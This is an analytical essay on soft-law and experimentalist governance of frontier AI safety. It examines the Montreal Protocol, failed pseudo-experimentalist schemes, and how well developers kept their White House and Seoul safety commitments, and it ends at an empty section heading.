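# Soft-law coordination of AI safety standards among developers and states

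## What soft law and experimentalist governance are

Soft law means rules that parties say they will follow but that no court or regulator can enforce as such. It includes voluntary commitments, codes of conduct, joint declarations and most technical standards. Binding law, or hard law, consists of statutes, regulations and treaties. A government can fine a company that breaks a statute, and when a state breaks a treaty, the other parties have legal grounds to respond, even if no court has power over that state. Most rules about the safety of the most capable AI systems are soft law. Since 2023, the companies that train these systems, known as frontier developers, have made safety promises to governments and the public, and governments have made promises to one another.

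Scholars define soft law differently. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, define it broadly, as any mechanism that helps direct AI toward ethically desirable goals. Their definition includes an insurer's demand for safety checks before it sells cover, and a journal's requirement of ethical conduct as a condition of publication. This seems too broad for judging promises between companies and states. An insurer can enforce its demand by refusing to pay, and a court may well back it, but in the hard cases in AI nobody has a comparable way to enforce a promise.

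### What people mean by a standard

The word "standard" turns up all over these documents, and people use it for at least three things.

Engineers usually use "standard" to mean a technical specification. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, opens with the definition used by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body that unites national standards organizations: "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". For AI, that might be a document that fixes how to test whether a model can break into computers, by specifying which tools the model gets, how many attempts it may make, and what counts as success. The brief also points out that such specifications are mostly voluntary, but policymakers can make one legally binding by referring to it in a regulation.

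Policymakers more often mean a safety practice they expect every developer to follow, such as letting outside experts test a model before release or reporting serious incidents within a fixed number of days.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability; a developer whose model reaches it has to put stronger safeguards in place. Developers set many of these thresholds themselves, in published policies generally called safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For example, a developer might allow only vetted customers to use a model that can carry out a complete attack on a well-defended company network without human help.

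The difference matters when a developer runs a test exactly as specified, finds that its model exceeds the threshold, and releases the model anyway. The developer has met a standard for test methods, but not one that prohibits release above the threshold. Diplomatic texts do not always distinguish between the two meanings. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which a group of governments and AI companies signed that November, uses "common technical standards" in one paragraph to refer to test methods, and "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities" in a later one to refer to obligations.

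### Why rule-makers choose rules they cannot enforce

The usual reason for using soft law is speed. The joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission typically revises a standard every five years, though it can start a revision at any time. AI can change a great deal in that period; ChatGPT did not exist five years before the Paris declaration. Legislatures face a similar problem when they write a number into a statute, because the number may mean little by the time the statute takes effect, and changing it takes another vote.

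Treaties are harder still. *Global Experimentalist Governance* (de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2014) observed that attempts after 1995 to build comprehensive new regimes between governments had generally failed, such as the Doha round of trade talks and the long effort at a comprehensive climate regime. Negotiators reached the Paris climate agreement in 2015, partly by letting each country set its own target.

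Wallach and colleagues, drawing on expert workshops in mid-2023, described policymakers as either working in an information vacuum or depending largely on research by the companies that deploy AI. A government in that position can hardly write a detailed rule, because it doesn't know what the rule should require, but it can ask companies for a promise and learn from how they carry it out.

Several governments have tried to close the gap by setting up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models. The 2024 policy brief adopts a definition of them as "safety-focused, state-backed, technocratic, domestic institutions". By August of that year the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and Canada each had one, and many observers considered the European Union's AI Office similar. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for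 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* lists the ten founding members of the institutes' network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Most of these institutes can test a model and advise on it, but they generally cannot forbid its release.

An obvious objection to soft law is that nobody can enforce it. A day after the declaration was signed in Paris, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought it lacked enforcement power. The Canadian technology outlet BetaKit, in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, also could not see how anyone would enforce the commitments, and noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not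 signed. The wording supports this criticism. Developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allowed some outside testing could therefore change nothing and plausibly claim to be keeping this promise.

Wallach and colleagues know that some states dismiss soft law as weak. They answer that a treaty would be better but that AI is developing too quickly to wait for one, and that states can use soft commitments to try out obligations before formalizing them. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948 without binding force. This is a fair answer, but the two binding human rights covenants that grew out of the declaration came only in 1966, and eighteen years is a long trial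 period for a technology that changes every few months. Of the five components in the governance scheme that Wallach and colleagues support, they think only the one with enforcement powers needs a treaty. They therefore more or less agree with the critics about enforcement, but they think the rest is worth having in the meantime.

### The experimentalist cycle

Experimentalist governance is a more ambitious answer to the same objection. It means making rules by a repeated cycle of broad goals, local discretion, peer review and revision. De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, two legal scholars and a political scientist, start from people who broadly know what outcome they want and do not know how to get it. Under those conditions a detailed rule with strong enforcement behind it could do harm, because it might lock everybody into the wrong method. De Búrca and colleagues describe five steps:

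1. People with a stake in a problem discuss it and find that they see it in broadly the same way.
2. They agree on a framework with open-ended goals.
3. They leave the work of reaching those goals to the people closest to it, who have considerable freedom to adapt the framework to their own circumstances.
4. Those people report back continuously, and their peers review the results.
5. Everyone re-examines the goals and the methods at regular intervals, and revises them where the reviews give reason to.

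Peer review in this sense means that other participants, or reviewers they accept, examine what one participant did and what resulted. In an external audit, by contrast, a body independent of the company checks its conduct against a stated standard. Peer reviewers can begin before a standard is finished, because they compare several attempts at the same goal. The participant under review must explain its choices and, typically, justify its results by measures that all participants have agreed on and can change later. De Búrca and colleagues expect this process to help the group learn what works and to make each member accountable to the others.

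Their main illustration is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, an agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. When it came into force in 1989, the parties agreed that the ozone layer was under threat, but not on how large the risk was or whether industry could find substitutes. So they fixed a first schedule of cuts and committed to reassessing their controls every four years. Committees for separate sectors, such as refrigerants and solvents, brought together regulators and the industries that used the chemicals. Working groups visited plants and ran pilot projects with new substances. Where no substitute existed, a committee could exempt an essential use or allow more time. A very small secretariat, with six to eight programme officers by one count, pooled information but had little or no power to give orders, which is typical of coordinating bodies.

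Experimentalist governance and soft law are separate things, and an arrangement can have either without the other. The Montreal Protocol, the theory's showcase, was experimentalist, but it is a binding treaty, and its phase-out targets were mandatory however often the parties revised them. A declaration that its signatories never revisit is soft law without being experimentalist. In AI, people hope to run the full cycle on soft law alone, and Montreal is not evidence of whether that can work. De Búrca and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They offer the five steps as an ideal type, a pure form that real institutions only approximate, and they expressly decline to evaluate successes and failures.

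The Montreal parties also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, and in the early years there were threats of trade sanctions. De Búrca and colleagues call this a penalty default, a worse outcome that the parties face if they do not cooperate. In the pure case, none of the parties favours this outcome, and it takes much of the decision out of their hands. The term is also used more loosely. It covers European Union sanctions on member states that failed to report their data, and de Búrca and colleagues allow in a footnote that an effective consumer boycott can work in a similar way. For AI companies, the obvious candidate is a strict law. But such a threat works only on companies that fear it, and a large company that could easily afford a licensing regime when its smaller rivals could not might be content to see the voluntary scheme collapse.

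### One promise, taken through the cycle

Three hypothetical frontier developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, want to promise to test their models for cyber misuse.

They begin by meeting with two AI safety institutes, some security researchers and a company that runs hospitals. Everyone accepts that AI models are getting better at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and that criminals will take advantage of this. The participants disagree about how soon this will happen and how much harm it will do, but they agree on enough to proceed.

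Next they set the goal that no member will release a model that gives attackers serious help unless it has safeguards to match. They deliberately leave "serious help" undefined because any definition at this stage would be a guess.

Each company then tests its model in its own way. Alder runs its model through a set of hacking puzzles. Birch hires an outside team to measure how much further amateurs get with the model than with a search engine. Cedar publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and alter them. It tests a copy with the safeguards removed, because someone will probably remove them soon after release.

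Every six months the three companies report their methods and results in a common format, and staff from the other companies and the institutes review them. Birch's staff notice that Alder gives its model only one attempt at each puzzle, although real attackers try again. If a model solves a certain puzzle one time in five, and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Alder had reported 20 per cent, and now has to explain to its rivals why it allowed only one attempt.

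At the revision meeting, the members agree to allow ten attempts and to also test a copy without safeguards, because thieves can steal weights that a company never meant to publish. They replace the puzzles that every model now solves with harder ones. The puzzle library has become a revisable benchmark, a shared test that the participants agree to update as evidence and technology change. They may also rewrite the goal. If Birch's study shows that the model helps amateurs little but skilled attackers a lot, the members can define "serious help." They repeat the process six months later.

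The government has made it known that it will require a licence for every new model if the scheme fails. None of the three wants that, which is a large part of why Alder attended despite the embarrassment.

If Alder instead thanked its reviewers but kept allowing one attempt, and nothing happened as a result, the scheme would be pseudo-experimentalist. This means that the outward parts of the cycle are all there, but review changes neither anyone's conduct nor the rules. Reports would still come out and meetings would still take place twice a year, so an outsider would have trouble telling this scheme from the working one.

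### The main instruments

Six instruments make up most of the soft law on frontier AI safety. The EU Code of Practice is a borderline case between soft and binding law, because companies sign it voluntarily but use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which is binding. None of the six is a treaty, which affects even how their signatories are counted.

The Paris declaration is a good example. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, with a note that the text remains open to new endorsements. The Government.nl list, a day later, has nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, and mentions no civil society groups. Britain and Sierra Leone may have joined late. Japan's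 inclusion is harder to explain, because an Arabic-language elbalad.news report on the Paris meeting quoted the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, as saying that Tokyo had decided not to sign and did not want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage. Either Japan changed its mind very quickly or whoever compiled the Dutch list confused the country with Sakana AI.

Even the wording of the call varies between copies. The host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch copy both list "verification" among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian copy does not. Unlike a typical treaty, the call seems to have no authentic text and no depositary, the office that keeps the official list of parties.

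The counts in the table are for the launch, except where it gives a later date.

| Date | Instrument | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House voluntary AI commitments | 7 companies |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct | No company signatures; the G7 leaders issued it for developers to follow |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16 companies |
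| 10 July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | More than two dozen companies by August 2025 |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The US president and 6 companies |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris declaration on AI safety and security | 6 governments, 10 companies and 4 civil society groups (Prime Minister of Canada); 9 governments and 9 companies (Government.nl) |

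## When experimentalist governance works and when it fails

The experimentalist cycle is older than any of the six AI instruments, and its record in other fields gives some idea of when it works. Scholars who helped develop the theory wrote much of that record, so it warrants some caution.

### The four conditions

In their 2014 article, de Búrca and colleagues proposed four conditions under which they expect experimentalist governance to thrive. They call these conditions hypotheses and admit that they have no complete theory.

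1. Governments cannot write a comprehensive set of rules and effectively monitor compliance. Usually this is because nobody at the centre can foresee what a rule will do locally, or because events will soon overtake even a good rule.
2. Governments agree on basic principles, though only thinly. They share a goal and leave open how to reach it.
3. Civil society takes part, by putting problems on the agenda or by helping to solve them.
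4. The key participants are willing to cooperate or, where some are reluctant, somebody can place them under a penalty default.

Experimentalist governance works when people agree on a goal but not yet on how to reach it, a condition De Búrca and colleagues call the "Goldilocks Zone". If everybody already accepts one solution, a government can simply write it down as a rule. It also fails when people dispute the goal itself, because they then have nothing to compare their attempts against.

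*New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013), the longer paper behind the article, appears to allow companies as well as campaign groups to meet the civil society condition. On that reading, any scheme that AI developers join would meet it. The condition is only useful if it requires participants who are independent of the regulated companies and can raise issues those companies would rather avoid.

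A penalty default is not always necessary. The 2013 paper treats the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities as a working experimentalist regime that emerged without a threat from any powerful state. The threat matters when an important actor would rather not take part, because that actor could otherwise obstruct the scheme without penalty.

The 2013 paper also has a different fourth condition, that the issue must not be a matter of high politics. De Búrca and colleagues mean issues where governments directly control the decisions, the uncertainty comes from what other states will do, and mistakes have very serious consequences. Their example is nuclear weapons during the Cold War, which states dealt with through detailed treaties, with monitoring to assure each side that the other was complying.

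The 2014 list omits this condition, but De Búrca and colleagues retain part of the idea when they warn that the cycle is unlikely to thrive where there is substantial conflict over who gains and who loses, no penalty default is available or effective, and the potential harm from a poor response is severe and irreversible.

The hypothetical developers Alder, Birch and Cedar show why this combination is so bad. Suppose their reviews find that anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model in an afternoon. A rule against publishing weights would end Cedar's business but not hurt the other two, so Cedar has a strong incentive to dispute the evidence or delay the revision meeting. If Cedar releases a dangerous model in the meantime, the experimentalist remedy of learning from the mistake and doing better in the next round is not much use, because nobody can recall the copies.

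### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol is the theory's best case, and it came after a decade of failure. In the 1970s scientists began to suspect that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. American consumers reacted quickly. De Búrca and colleagues report that US sales of aerosol cans fell by 25 per cent in 1975, after growing by about that much every year for two decades. US agencies soon more or less banned CFCs as propellants, but most European governments would not follow. European producers, led by the British company ICI, suspected that their American competitors already had substitutes and wanted an international ban to gain an advantage. They were wrong, as the American company DuPont had stopped developing promising substitutes in 1981 because it saw no market for them.

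By the mid-1980s the scientific evidence was stronger. A review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization, which involved nearly all the leading figures in the debate, found that even 3 per cent annual growth in world output of these chemicals would probably lead to dangerous depletion. Supporters of a treaty could now plausibly argue that if the talks failed, the US would restrict trade in the chemicals on its own. De Búrca and colleagues identify this threat as the penalty default that persuaded hesitant parties to negotiate.

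The first target was largely a guess. A late-2020 essay in Boston Review describes it as a 50 per cent cut in the most widely used chemicals by 1998, and says the parties did not agree that half was the right amount. Each country reported its production, imports and exports every year, and the parties measured cuts against 1986 levels. Every four years, they carried out reassessments using reports from expert panels on the science, the environment, the technology and the economics. The parties tightened some targets and relaxed others that proved unexpectedly hard to meet.

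Most of the learning happened in the technical committees that judged substitutes. Their formal members came from regulators, standard-setters and the industries that used the chemicals. Companies that made the chemicals could join the working groups but not the committees, which lowered the risk of producers steering their own regulators. A committee that refused an exemption had to explain its reasons in detail and give guidance on how to manage without one.

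The solvents committee learned that AT&T and a small firm had made a cleaner for circuit boards out of terpenes, which the large CFC producers had ignored. On a site visit, its experts saw a German machine that soldered in a controlled atmosphere, so the parts needed less cleaning. Several companies agreed to buy the machine and exchanged reports on how to improve it. On the committee for halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers, firefighting experts worked out that people could test equipment without releasing any gas.

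Poorer countries did not want to pay for switching. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person per year could delay their cuts, and rich countries paid into a fund that covered the agreed extra costs. At first the fund approved projects one at a time. During the 1990s it began to require each country to set up a national ozone office and write a plan for each sector, and countries often revised these plans as they gained experience.

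Abram and Antonia Chayes, two leading proponents of the protocol, thought a treaty of this kind needed a strong, well-staffed central body. Instead, its secretariat had six to eight programme officers with hardly any power. De Búrca and colleagues think this weakness helped, because a centre with little authority has to take account of what people in the field report. They may be right, but the secretariat could stay small partly because the World Bank and three UN agencies, all much larger, did the expensive work of administering the fund.

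It is hard to say how much the cycle contributed to the success. DuPont eventually broke with the rest of the industry and demanded a phase-out, for what Boston Review describes as commercial reasons. DuPont made most of its money from other chemicals, so the ozone problem was a large liability arising from a small part of its business, and the substitutes might prove more profitable. Once it moved, its competitors had to keep up. A treaty with rigid targets might also have worked in that situation. The best evidence for the cycle is probably the work on solvents and halons, because observers had expected the least progress there and the committees spread solutions that large producers had overlooked.

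### Three failures

De Búrca and colleagues also briefly describe three pseudo-experimentalist schemes, which had the outward parts of the cycle but did not work. Their accounts rely largely on earlier studies.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) was founded just after the First World War, during a global movement to ban sweatshops. Its members agreed on detailed conventions, such as one on the minimum age of seafarers, and experts reviewed compliance every year. By the mid-1990s, many people inside the ILO could see that the system was not working. The conventions were often too detailed to apply widely, the experts did not know enough about conditions on the ground, and governments typically ignored their reports. The leadership then tried something close to the experimentalist cycle. It reduced the conventions to a set of core standards, planned to include campaign groups in the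 reviews, and offered technical help to countries that wrote plans to fix their problems.

The reforms failed because employers' associations and trade unions each held a veto over policy and increasingly could not agree on anything concrete. They also refused to let other groups speak for workers and firms in places where neither was present.

Vetoes cannot be the whole explanation, though. The committee that ran the Montreal fund gave one veto to developed countries as a group and another to developing countries, and the fund worked. Both groups presumably wanted it to spend its money. The ILO's employers and unions could tolerate deadlock, and de Búrca and colleagues mention no threat that would have harmed them if they failed to agree.

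The EU's Open Method of Coordination is a soft-law procedure for areas where member states keep most of the power, such as employment. Ministers set broad goals, countries submit action plans, and everyone compares results against agreed indicators. Countries that fall behind face no formal sanctions. On employment, established groups such as trade unions blocked efforts to open the process to others and limited their own contributions. They already had access to policymakers, so they had little to gain from a new forum. In the parallel process on social exclusion, the organizations that represented marginal groups had much less access, and they took part wholeheartedly.

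The poverty-reduction programmes of the international financial institutions, chiefly the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, failed because the people at the centre agreed too much. Each poor country was supposed to write its own strategy, with broad public participation, and revise it based on experience. But officials and experts at the institutions were sure they already knew how to reduce poverty, and they dealt mainly with finance ministries that thought the same way. They had little interest in what governments might report back, and the governments knew this, so they followed the process only as a formality.

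### Can the theory be wrong?

De Búrca and colleagues say they want a separate name for these failures because people could otherwise wrongly take the poor performance of pseudo-experimentalist schemes as falsifying the theory.

If schemes that succeed count as experimentalist and schemes that fail count as pseudo-experimentalist, no failure can count against the theory. De Búrca and colleagues partly address this by listing five defining features that an observer can look for without knowing how a scheme turned out. But one of these features is an established practice of revising the rules after peer review. A scheme whose reviews never change anything arguably fails the definition, so it is nearly true by definition that experimentalist schemes revise their rules. Researchers can still test whether schemes with open goals, wide participation and regular reporting go on to revise their rules,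 and whether the revisions make things better.

People have not applied the label consistently either. Sabel and Zeitlin's *New Architecture of Experimentalist Governance* listed employment promotion among the EU policy areas to which experimentalist architecture had spread. Their *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (2011) named open methods of coordination as one of the forms it takes. Two years later, Sabel co-wrote the paper that uses the employment method as an example of pseudo-experimentalism. A later policy brief from ACES, a centre for European studies at the University of Amsterdam, which cites work from 2016, still includes employment promotion among the "well-documented examples" of genuine experimentalism. These statements are compatible, because a scheme can have the right architecture and still work badly. But on this record, an observer could not have known which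 label the employment method deserved until it had disappointed people.

The four conditions have a similar weakness, because De Búrca and colleagues generalized them partly from the three failures in their 2013 paper and said they had not yet tested them. The failures therefore fit the conditions automatically and are not evidence for them. There is also some disagreement about whether the conditions matter much. Sabel and Zeitlin wrote in 2011 that transnational experimentalist regimes did not need a narrow set of favourable conditions to succeed.

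Calling an agreement experimentalist can be a testable claim. According to Boston Review, the Paris climate agreement looks experimentalist because countries set their own targets and review them periodically, but its rulebook makes intrusive review impossible. Anyone can check this in the rulebook without waiting to see what happens to emissions.

### What critics and later studies found

The best-known critic, the political scientist Tanja Börzel, asked in *Experimentalist governance in the EU* (2012) whether the concept differed from existing ones, how common such schemes were, how they affected policy, and whether they made the EU more or less democratic. Her subtitle, "The emperor's new clothes?", suggests her doubts. In the same symposium, Fossum called the idea a useful heuristic but examined its micro-foundations, which concern why individual participants would behave as the cycle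 requires. The reply, *Experimentalism in the EU* (2012), centres on the claim that experimentalist forms arise and spread when people face uncertainty. That claim is about when such schemes appear, so it could be true even if they achieved very little.

*An institutionalist view on experimentalist governance* examines the EU's Cohesion Policy, which funds regional development. The policy has the experimentalist form, in which local experience is meant to inform policy design, but this feedback seems to be blocked. The paper calls the link between this kind of organization and actual learning "highly precarious". It infers the blockage from persistent debates about whether the policy adds any value. This evidence is indirect, because such debates can go on for years even when a policy works.

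The most careful test of experimentalist governance concerns the EU electricity market. From the 1990s the EU tried to connect closed national markets, and much of the early work took place in the Florence Electricity Forum, an informal body of officials, regulators and companies. Burkhard Eberlein, who studied the sector up to the late 2000s, argued that experimentalism was most important at the start, when nobody knew how to price or share the lines between countries. As workable answers emerged, participants could see more clearly what they would lose under each rule. They would then fight over the rules, and much of the rule-making would move to ordinary law.

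Rangoni and Zeitlin (2021), in *Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing?*, set this prediction against the opposite one, that each solution raises new questions and so keeps the cycle going. They traced how the rules had changed. For access to cross-border lines, participants first replaced methods such as first come, first served with auctions, then had to choose a type of auction, and then a way to link the markets. A German-Danish method was a serious rival to a single pricing algorithm for all markets until it twice failed to launch and then produced incoherent results. The experts settled on the single algorithm, which the EU's agency for energy regulators estimates is worth about €1 billion a year. The 2015 regulation that made it binding also requires a check every two years on how well it works. Rangoni and Zeitlin found no return to fixed rules enforced from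 above and conclude that the evidence favours the self-reinforcing view.

This is a real test, because the rules could have developed as Eberlein predicted, but it has limits. Zeitlin is one of the theory's main developers, and he and Rangoni acknowledge that a single sector cannot settle the matter. They mostly measured whether review continued, and the ILO's annual reviews continued for decades without doing much good. When Zeitlin and Rangoni wrote, nobody had amended any of the newer binding network codes, which the agency's director attributed mainly to the codes being so recent. The German-Danish trial is better evidence, because a failed experiment settled which rule everyone adopted. But binding EU law backed the whole process, so, as with Montreal, it is hard to infer much about soft law alone.

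Eberlein's mechanism is still worth taking seriously even if he was wrong about electricity. Companies may agree to explore a problem together because none of them knows yet who will lose. Once good reviews reveal who will lose, the companies might no longer be willing to cooperate.

Rangoni and Zeitlin also list four favourable conditions, which only partly overlap with those in the 2014 article. Two notable ones are that the participants depend on one another and that no single participant can impose its preferred solution. *EU Regulation Between Uniformity, Differentiation, and Experimentalism* (Zeitlin and Rangoni, 2022) compares electricity with banking and ties its findings to situations of high interdependence and high uncertainty.

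Research on human rights treaties offers some support for the civil society condition. In *Global Experimentalist Governance and Human Rights*, de Búrca reviews studies in which countries that ratified such treaties tended to improve their human rights records when they had an active civil society, some political liberalization and regular contact with the treaties' monitoring bodies. She takes this as a sign that the treaties work through their experimentalist features. But this is a correlation, and a liberalizing country with active campaign groups might well have improved without the treaty.

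### A checklist for AI

The questions below apply the conditions and failures to AI safety schemes. Readers should answer them from the scheme's documents and the participants' conduct before asking whether the scheme made AI safer, because otherwise the labelling problem recurs.

1. Could a government write this rule today and check whether developers comply? If so, that part of the problem may need an ordinary law.
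2. Can the participants state a goal that they all share, while still disagreeing about how to reach it?
3. Who would lose most from the likely revisions, and can they block them with a veto or by leaving? Can any one participant simply impose its own solution?
4. Could a mistake in one cycle do harm that the next cycle cannot undo? The answer depends partly on how long a cycle lasts. Four years was apparently short enough for refrigerants.
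5. Do governments treat the matter as high politics, so that the main uncertainty is what a rival state will do?
6. Who takes part besides developers and governments, and can they put an awkward subject on the agenda?
7. Do the reviewers know enough, and see enough, to find a problem that the participant has not reported?
8. What happens to a participant that refuses to cooperate? Somebody has to be able and willing to carry out the threat, and the participant has to find it worse than cooperating.
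9. Which review has changed a participant's conduct or the shared rules? An answer should name both the review and the change. If nobody can name one after, say, two full cycles, the scheme is pseudo-experimentalist, even if no AI system has caused any harm in the meantime. If people can name several and the scheme has still made nobody safer, it should keep the experimentalist label and count as evidence against the theory.

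## What developers promised and how much of it they did

The experimentalist cycle starts with broad goals that each participant pursues in its own way. AI developers have had such goals since July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies that joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

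### The White House commitments

The table divides each promise in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) into a part that outsiders could check and a part that they could not see or that is undefined. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do.

| Promise | What an outsider can check | What an outsider cannot check |
|---|---|---|
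| 1. Red-team models, with company staff and with outside experts | Whether the company reports an outside test | How hard the testers tried |
| 2. Share information about dangers with companies and governments | Whether the company has joined a forum | What the members tell one another |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Very little | Who has access, and whether the safeguards work |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | The terms of the reward scheme | What the company does with the reports |
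| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images | Whether the mark is there | What counts as a "robust" mark |
| 6. Publish reports on capabilities, limits and safety tests | Whether a report exists and what it covers | What the company left out |
| 7. Prioritize research on risks to society | Whether the company publishes research | What "protecting children" requires |
| 8. Use frontier AI on society's greatest challenges | Whether the company has announced a project | How much support is enough |

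The original text also limited any promise that mentioned particular models to those more powerful overall than every model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, this let a company slightly behind the leaders release a model as strong as GPT-4 without red-teaming it or publishing a report. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version covered any model stronger than the company's own previous best. Neither version assigned anyone to check what the companies did.

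### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a second set of promises to the British and South Korean governments. The companies include Zhipu from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral from France, according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

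Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them and what it would do if a model crossed one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if nothing could keep the risk below the threshold.

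Anyone can check whether a framework came out on time and whether it contains thresholds. The other promises are looser. Companies should consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate". They may withhold commercially sensitive details if they judge that publication would do more harm than good. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so. The promise not to deploy depends on thresholds that the company sets and tests that it mostly runs itself, so a breach is hard to spot unless the company reports it.

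The text allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. But they owe this explanation to the public in general, and other participants do not meet afterward to compare results.

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how many of the White House promises sixteen companies had kept. They cut the text into 30 short excerpts, two to seven per promise, and turned each one into a yes-or-no question, which they call an indicator. A company earned a point for each indicator if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the excerpt describes. They did not count news reports or leaks.

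Two of the researchers answered all 480 questions separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 363 questions, or 75.6 per cent, which the paper calls substantial. This is a little generous, because two people who each said yes at random half the time would agree on about half the questions. Correcting for chance agreement gives (0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.5, which statisticians usually call moderate. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises.

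On average, the companies earned just over half the points. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 4 out of 30. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies.

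Some points were easy to earn. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. The promise to mark AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92 per cent, but half the companies made no such models and received full points anyway. Without the four indicators for that promise, the overall mean falls to about 47 per cent. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

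The lowest score was for protecting model weights, and it shows how the method works. The promise gives three questions:

1. Does the company keep its weights in a secure environment?
2. Does it have a programme to detect threats from insiders?
3. Does it limit access to staff who need it?

Anthropic's documents earned it the first two points. OpenAI and Microsoft earned the first and third because both described a secure research environment and access controls. Amazon earned only the first, and Google only the third. Three companies therefore scored 2/3, two scored 1/3 and the other eleven scored zero, for an average of 17 per cent across all sixteen.

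This is the figure in the abstract, but the results section has 22.9 per cent because of a discrepancy over Palantir. In the text, Palantir is among the eleven companies with zero, but in the chart of individual scores it has all three points, which raises the sum to 11/3 and the average to 22.9 per cent. The zero is probably right, because according to the text no company got full marks and only Anthropic described an insider-threat programme. Wang and colleagues' overall mean also varies between copies of the paper. It is 52 per cent in the abstract on the journal's website and 53 or 54 elsewhere. These discrepancies do not change the general findings.

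### Disclosure and conduct

A zero in this study means the scorers found no public evidence. OpenAI got no point for an insider-threat programme, but it may well have one. Only the sixth promise, on public reports, required companies to publish anything of this kind, and a company that described its security in full would help thieves. The promise to protect model weights did not fit several signatories, which largely do not develop models and so had few weights to protect.

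A point also proves little about a company's conduct. OpenAI earned all three points for red-teaming. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first promises, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." This is one person's account and may be unfair to OpenAI, but even if it were entirely true, the study's rules would not have allowed it to lower the score. Wang and colleagues chose those rules partly for fairness, since companies then control their own scores through what they publish. However, this also means a company can score well by writing about its tests at length.

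The two sources also seem to disagree about rewards for finding flaws. Transformer reported that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models, and that the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks. The companies may have widened their schemes in the second half of 2024. Both sources could also be right, because the promise is so vague that a scheme with large exclusions arguably satisfies it.

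A developer's promise is easier to check when it has a named recipient, because the recipient knows whether the promise was kept, whatever the developer publishes. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British AI safety institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the institute that access.

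The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the promises, and more disclosure would not fix that. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the promises better, rather than because it had more time. To find out, researchers would have to score the same companies' documents from before July 2023, and ideally those of some companies that never signed.

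### Who met the Seoul deadline

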